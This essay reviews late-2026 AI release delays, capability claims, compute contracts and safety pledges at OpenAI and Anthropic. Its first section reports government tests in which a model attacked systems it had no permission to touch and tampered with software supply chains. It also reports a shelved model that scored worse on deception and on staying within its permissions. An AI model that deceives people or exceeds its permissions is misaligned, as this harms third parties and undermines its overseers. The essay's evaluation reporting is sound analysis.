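OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

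The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and nine weeks later it released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted security customers. This split let OpenAI sell Astra to programmers, lawyers and students before it had found a safe way to sell the most dangerous capabilities. The delay mainly affected security firms, which had to wait for the cyber capabilities they most wanted.

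The split depends on the filters that enforce it, because the model behind them is still able to hack. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to touch in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In these attacks, the model tampered with software that its targets relied on. Nobody had asked it to do so, and all the attacks took place inside a simulation. The results are weak evidence of how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use with its filters on. The institute published them on 28 September, 25 days after customers had begun to use the model.

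### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on deception and on staying within its permissions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among the year's safety incidents. It reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

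The October date seems to have been an internal plan. The public learned of it from the report that OpenAI had dropped it, and nothing in that coverage suggests an earlier announcement. OpenAI therefore withdrew a model without breaking a public promise. No customer had planned around October, so the company owed no refunds and could have disappointed only its own staff and perhaps a few partners. It lost whatever it had spent on the model and would have earned from it that autumn.

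OpenAI's silence about the release date probably helps explain why it could act on the test results, but the timing would have made any company careful. Hugging Face was still in the news, and KTVU's list for 28 September also includes a report by Transluce, a research laboratory, about AI agents that had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce said that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Releasing a model that was known to exceed its permissions could have been ruinous at that time. The results may also have been so bad that OpenAI would have stopped even if it had publicly promised an October release. In the earlier numerical example of a release decision, an announced date changes the outcome only when the test results are moderately bad.

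Customers also had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. A developer loses less by withholding a slightly better model if it already sells one of the best available than if its last model is a year out of date.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Eleven days later, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He proposed laws to make companies slow down enough to get through what he considered the most dangerous period, though he wrote that stopping or pausing AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He also disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed some of its own work.

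The delay that attracted the most attention was to *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it first wanted better security and better alignment (roughly, models that behave as their developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph about the decision. He said that no incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress by January.

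The essay also described delays to existing models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had separately restricted its own employees' use of one advanced model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

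Several reports confused these delays. Anthropic postponed by six weeks the training of a model that did not exist yet. Amodei did not say how long the separate pause in releases would last, which depended on the filters. Nolan (2026) correctly explained that Anthropic had postponed training, but the headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. CyberScoop reported that the six weeks applied to the public release of the company's latest model, so someone who read only that report might expect a finished model to go on sale in January. Pre-training can take months, and further training and safety tests come after it, so customers were unlikely to see the delayed model until well into 2027.

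Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* both distinguished between the two. IANS also noted that smaller research projects were continuing and that Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The company was therefore still releasing some products around the time it was delaying others.

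Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose nearly half that lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay in 2025.

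Outsiders cannot easily check that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. The company's staffing changes are harder to explain as public relations. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

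Anthropic had not publicly promised to start training in November, so it broke no commitment by waiting. But the announcement created a conditional commitment, because outsiders now expect training to start in January unless Anthropic says that its safety work has fallen short. The condition should make a second postponement easier, since Amodei has already told investors that it might happen. But it depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. If the condition were a stated test result, there would be less room for argument in January about whether the company had met it.

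### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 per cent higher on the day of the essay and closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45. This looks like the opposite of what Hendricks and Singhal found, which was that shares fell when companies announced that a product would be late. Perhaps investors thought Anthropic had become less likely to cause an expensive disaster. They may also have liked the prospect of laws that would slow its rivals.

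Some investors may have bought shares for a reason that had nothing to do with caution. Nolan reports rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them exaggerated. The share price was also unusually unstable. Scripps News reports that the company was worth as much as $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion, a fall of 35 per cent in less than two weeks.

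One day's trading in such a new share counts against the idea that investors always punish delay, at least when the company has named no date and gives a reason they can accept. It cannot show that the stock market rewards delay.

Anthropic's shareholders also have less power over its management than those of most companies. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, a company that belongs to its founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors who dislike a delay cannot vote Amodei out, though they can sell their shares, which would hurt the founders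 and every employee who owns some.

### How computing contracts make waiting more expensive

A developer may have made very large commitments to its suppliers even if it has promised its customers nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Many such contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the developer must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

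The developer's income is much less certain. Most business customers pay for how much they use a model, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. If a rival releases a better model while Anthropic is waiting, Anthropic could lose customers and still have to pay its bills.

Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a week and need $60 million a week of servers. A developer that rents servers by the week can postpone both the release and the rental, so each week of delay costs it $40 million in lost profit. If it has signed a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $60 million whether or not it releases the model, so each week of delay costs it the full $100 million. The contract makes delay two and a half times as expensive, even though the developer has not announced a release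 date.

This assumes that the servers sit idle, but AI developers can usually find another use for them. If the developer in the example could earn $50 million a week by running its older models on the spare servers, each week of delay would cost it $50 million, only a little more than it would with no contract.

Anthropic is in a similar position. In its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, it describes computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more than it can supply. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. When Anthropic postpones a training run, it can therefore give some of the servers to paying customers and may even earn more for a few weeks. The delay hurts it later if its next model arrives after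 a rival's.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The company removed the total from the public version of its prospectus, so journalists and analysts have had to use leaked drafts or add up the separate contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains how Reuters and MarketWatch arrived at different figures. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of a later draft, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a figure based on a close reading of the public filing.

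| Figure | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, from a confidential draft, September 2026 | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it payable whatever happens |
| More than $600 billion | Wall Street Journal, from a later draft, October 2026, relayed by Freedom Bunker | Commitments after further deals |
| Up to $750 billion | The same report | Adds up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
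| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz, from the public filing | Their own estimates of what Anthropic has signed up for |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, October 2026 | Firm commitments together with spending that may never happen |

The totals differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts through the autumn and partly because people count different things. If 80 per cent of the $518 billion was unavoidable, Anthropic was committed as of September to paying about $414 billion and could still have avoided the other $104 billion. MarketWatch's $807 billion mixes contracts with different terms, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic would owe if its business went badly. The $414 billion is more useful for judging the pressure to release a model, since spending that the company can decline adds no pressure.

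The totals also don't show when the money is due. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic expects to spend some of it by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. It will have to more than double that to cover those five contracts alone.

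OpenAI has talked about even larger sums. In November 2025 Altman said the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. By February 2026, according to CNBC, it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Over five years, that is $120 billion a year, close to the estimate for Anthropic's five largest deals. The two OpenAI figures cover different periods and may count different things, but if OpenAI could reduce its plans so much in three months, it was evidently not bound to carry out all of them. Such a plan puts less pressure on a developer than a smaller sum it has signed a contract to spend.

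### Why both companies delayed anyway

Anthropic postponed its training run and OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so these contracts did not make delay unbearable. Both companies had also paused some of their training in the summer, after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic could easily afford to wait six weeks. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. That would pay for the five largest deals for about 15 months with no revenue. The November share sale raised another $81 billion, though some of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

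Competitors slowing down at the same time also helped. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to a better model, but if its main rival is waiting too, those customers have fewer alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies had endorsed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the summer pauses. The break-ins explain the pauses at least as well, since both companies had just learned what their models could do to outsiders.

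Only a month before its own delay, Anthropic had given investors a prospectus that, in Mowshowitz's reading, treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. He concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. He was right that it did not intend to stop while others carried on, but he underestimated how much it would slow down alone. Anthropic may be willing to delay for weeks but not for a year.

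It is hard to say how much the contracts influenced any of these decisions. Companies announce some delays, but they do not disclose when they would have delayed a model if they had owed their suppliers less. A developer might have cut testing from a month to two weeks because it owed suppliers money, and outsiders would see only that the model came out on time.

The pressure will also grow as the new equipment arrives. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of about $2 billion on computing every six weeks. Once suppliers have delivered everything in the five largest deals, those deals alone will cost it about $12 billion every six weeks. If customers still want more computing power than Anthropic can supply, it can use those servers during a delay. Otherwise, it will pay for idle machines while it waits for test results.

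## How have AI developers' capability claims and targets held up?

Capability claims are harder to check than release dates, because a customer needs to know what the claim means and how it was tested. AI developers often decide both themselves.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. The Information described this as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI has since called it a goal. Sam Altman said at the time that the company might fail completely, so the statement was more a target than a forecast or promise.

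OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, a post published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". The post defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes one three-day task in ten counts as able to carry out such tasks, just like one that completes nine in ten. OpenAI also reported that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That doesn't contradict the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too. But it leaves unclear how much of the work the AI intern does.

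On 18 November OpenAI published an update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that in October agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours with no human help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

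These differences make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give to agents, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring tasks, with a 79 per cent success rate, and work on serving software, with a 25 per cent success rate. If 20 per cent of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25 ≈ 36 per cent. If researchers then shifted towards what agents did well and made monitoring 60 per cent of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 57 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

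The choice of success rate also makes a great difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, estimates the length of task that agents complete four times out of five. The estimate for Google's agents is about nine minutes. For OpenAI's agents it is about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks, which is still less than an intern would normally be trusted with.

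Still, an agent can be useful without being reliable. If a researcher can tell within five minutes that an agent has failed, she loses little by letting it try a six-hour task, and she saves most of a day whenever it succeeds. This may be why 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. They were choosing between two kinds of help, so we can't infer from their answers whether either could replace them.

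OpenAI's figures for how much its researchers use agents are even less informative about results. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the agents' total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

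The best evidence would be faster progress in the models themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, states that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's own version of the index, while Epoch's estimate for the field is 14 points a year since late 2024. The figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, but they suggest that the intern has so far made a modest difference to OpenAI's overall speed.

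OpenAI probably met the target under its own weak definition. Outsiders can't verify most of this, because the tasks came from OpenAI's private work and an AI system judged whether agents had completed them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unflattering numbers that Naam used to criticise it.

The 2028 target is more demanding. OpenAI wants a system that can make progress in deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Its researchers attributed all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November update, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people. A system that sometimes improves researchers' ideas is some way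 from an automated researcher, but OpenAI has until March 2028 and has not said how many good ideas the system would need to have.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", meaning that the model had reached the test's ceiling. Unlike the intern claim, this one concerned a test that someone outside OpenAI had written and run.

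ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all the games. An AI model plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember from one turn to the next.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it kept the model's hidden reasoning between turns and used "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep working from it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, including these.

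| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort and its own memory features than with maximum effort and only its notes. So most of what held it back on the Standard harness was probably losing track of what it had already worked out.

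The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should need only the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent score better shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it.

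OpenAI had argued for these test conditions before Astra came out, which weakens the suspicion that it chose them to flatter its new model. In July 2026, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, it tried retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game on which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol completed all six levels with the two settings on. OpenAI had an obvious motive to find fault with the test, but the fault was real enough that ARC Prize started reporting both kinds of result.

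News reports misleadingly compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. Astra is still far ahead when the two models are compared under the same conditions. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. If OpenAI's two settings would have tripled Sol's score, Sol would have scored about 23 per cent with them, against Astra's 99.9.

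OpenAI's claim was therefore true with one harness and false with the other, and the paragraph containing it did not mention harnesses. Outsiders could correct it the same day because ARC Prize published both scores. The test's games have fixed rules and clear endings, which most real work lacks, and ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI. It repeated this for Astra, so it could hardly be accused of changing its standard after the fact.

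### 722 mathematical manuscripts

A developer's claims ought to be easiest to check in mathematics, since a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had obtained a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

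A Lean check is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it does not establish that the formal statement has the same meaning as the accompanying English. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number between 2 and 3 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. A real mistake of this kind would be much harder to spot, and might be a definition that accidentally excludes all the difficult cases. A mathematician still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but can leave the hundreds of steps between them to the computer.

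Unless a proof is written in Lean, somebody has to read all of it to check it, which can take years. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of a conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years' work, a team of referees said they were only 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues removed the remaining doubt in 2014 by completing a proof that computers could check.

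At the start of December, the 722 manuscripts had been public for less than two months. Reading one a day would take a mathematician almost two years, and few people know enough to judge results in so many fields. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for settling the best-known question about the Navier–Stokes equations, considers a solution only if two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have generally accepted it. By that standard, a solution announced in September 2026 could not be confirmed before the autumn of 2028.

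OpenAI announced these results before most of the evidence about them was available, but it also published the material others needed to check them. It published no such material for the research intern. The manuscripts can't show how often the model fails. If it attempted 1,000 problems and solved 722, it is extraordinarily good at mathematics, but if it attempted 100,000, its users would need to discard a great many bad proofs. Outsiders could not test this themselves because OpenAI had not released the model when it published the manuscripts.

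### Ninety per cent of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

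Amodei's forecast was about code in general, while the figure covers one company that makes a coding assistant and whose employees are unusually keen to use it. The figure therefore doesn't establish that he was right but several months early. Nobody counts all the code written worldwide. Programmers also write a lot of code that they never merge, such as short scripts to rename files, and AI's share of that could be higher or lower than its share of merged code. Any estimate also depends on whether a function that Claude drafts and an engineer half rewrites is counted as AI-written.

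If Amodei's forecast meant all code everywhere, it was almost certainly wrong, since even Anthropic claimed only "more than 80 per cent" eight months after the deadline. It was still much closer than a forecast that little would change. He correctly predicted that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his, at a time when it wrote very little there.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80 per cent of them, the engineer writes 160, more than before, and if Claude writes 90 per cent, the engineer writes 80, only a little less than before. Claude's share could therefore rise from almost nothing to 90 per cent mainly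 because the total amount of code grew.

Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. METR has since provided a better measure, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

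These numbers can all be accurate. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and the best internal model had been in use for only part of the year. The 1.9 figure is a better measure of how fast AI is improving than the share of code, which is a sign of how engineers now spend their day.

### Claims that proved too cautious

A 1.9-fold acceleration was still more than many well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's estimate.

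OpenAI has also underestimated its models. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November, OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By July 2026, it was saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had been trying to answer since the 1970s. If that proof is right, a significant discovery came about two years earlier than OpenAI had forecast.

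Independent testers have made the same mistake. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI models might solve the games but would need many more moves than people do. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had no product to sell, so commercial motives can't explain all the errors in this field. Some happen because a technology that changes this quickly is hard to predict.

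Underestimating what a model can do does little harm when the estimate concerns a mathematical discovery, but it may delay safety measures that a developer has tied to its models' capabilities. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe, and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion.

The question came up again in November. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Roughly, a developer meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra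 works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

METR's central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and its interval extends well to either side, so the measurements alone don't settle the matter. The word "expects" favours Cotra. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and thought AI's contribution was growing, so a company that accepted those findings could reasonably expect the rate to pass two soon. However, Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR acknowledged the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

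Outsiders can't examine the evidence closely enough to decide whether Anthropic's capability claims have held up. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

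That danger is real, and it would be odd to demand that a company worried about the pace of AI publish details that could speed it up. But Anthropic also benefits from keeping those details from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous. They have METR's judgement, which is worth much more than the company's own, but little means of testing it. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against the threshold.

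## What became of safety pledges made before the means existed?

AI developers made many of their best-known safety pledges in 2023 and 2024, before they knew how to keep them. No agreed method existed for testing a model for dangerous abilities, and no developer could be confident of stopping a determined foreign spy agency from stealing its models.

### What sixteen companies told the White House

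In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws, sharing information about risks, protecting the weights of unreleased models and publishing reports on what their models could do.

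Nobody set up a way to check whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator these showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

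The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), ahead of Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with four points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure fits the scores they describe. Each company could score up to three points, one per indicator, for a maximum total of 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score with two points each, so the other two companies that scored anything must have scored one each. The total was therefore eight points, or 17 per cent.

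A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. Just one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without saying so publicly. It might have had a good reason for this, since describing defences in detail helps people trying to get past them. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would lose three points, a tenth of the total.

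The scores can also overstate how well companies did. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, yet many of them got points for labelling such output, which is covered by four of the 30 indicators. A point also doesn't show that a company acted because of its pledge. Rishi Bommasani, who later worked on the scoring study, reviewed the first signatories' own accounts of their progress for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). He said it wasn't clear whether the companies would have done the same things anyway.

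### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Models then on sale were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, make it substantially easier to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to hold back any of its models that reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready and, if necessary, to stop training more powerful ones.

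Anthropic didn't yet know what should count as ASL-4, so it left that level undefined and said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The deadline therefore depended on how fast its models improved.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters against questions about biological weapons. It called this a precaution, because its tests had not settled whether the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had still not defined ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added that its current policy did say which capabilities would call for ASL-4. But it had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was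 getting close to those capabilities, and the policy had no detailed ones. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but readers had to look for it in a marked-up copy linked from its page of past versions.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. Stopping a trusted engineer from stealing the weights is among the hardest problems in security, and the narrower standard may have been the only one Anthropic could meet. Still, Anthropic met the standard partly by narrowing it, as well as by building safeguards.

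In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards lagged. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old promise, it would publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping would not really have helped anyone. The second was that a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels, such as protecting weights from the most capable governments, without help from the state.

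In giving the second reason, Anthropic effectively admits that in 2023 it promised to meet standards without knowing whether it could. The first reason is harder to present as something it learned later, because it already had rivals in 2023. It had hoped its example would lead governments and other developers to adopt similar rules, but by 2026 it had largely stopped expecting that.

Critics answered that a promise to pause is most useful when a developer has much to lose by pausing. A promise that lapses whenever a rival is close behind gives little protection in a race. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually and never reach a point where anyone had to act. The Shuttle's engineers had accepted gradually worsening damage in much the same way.

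Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". In 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI, and several of the reviewers share its worries, but the reviewers still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+.

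The new policy has also done some good. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could therefore see where an informed outsider disagreed with Anthropic. And Anthropic postponed a training run that November, when its old promise no longer bound it.

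### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over those four years. Nobody knew whether the research could succeed, but OpenAI could provide the computing power because it had already secured it.

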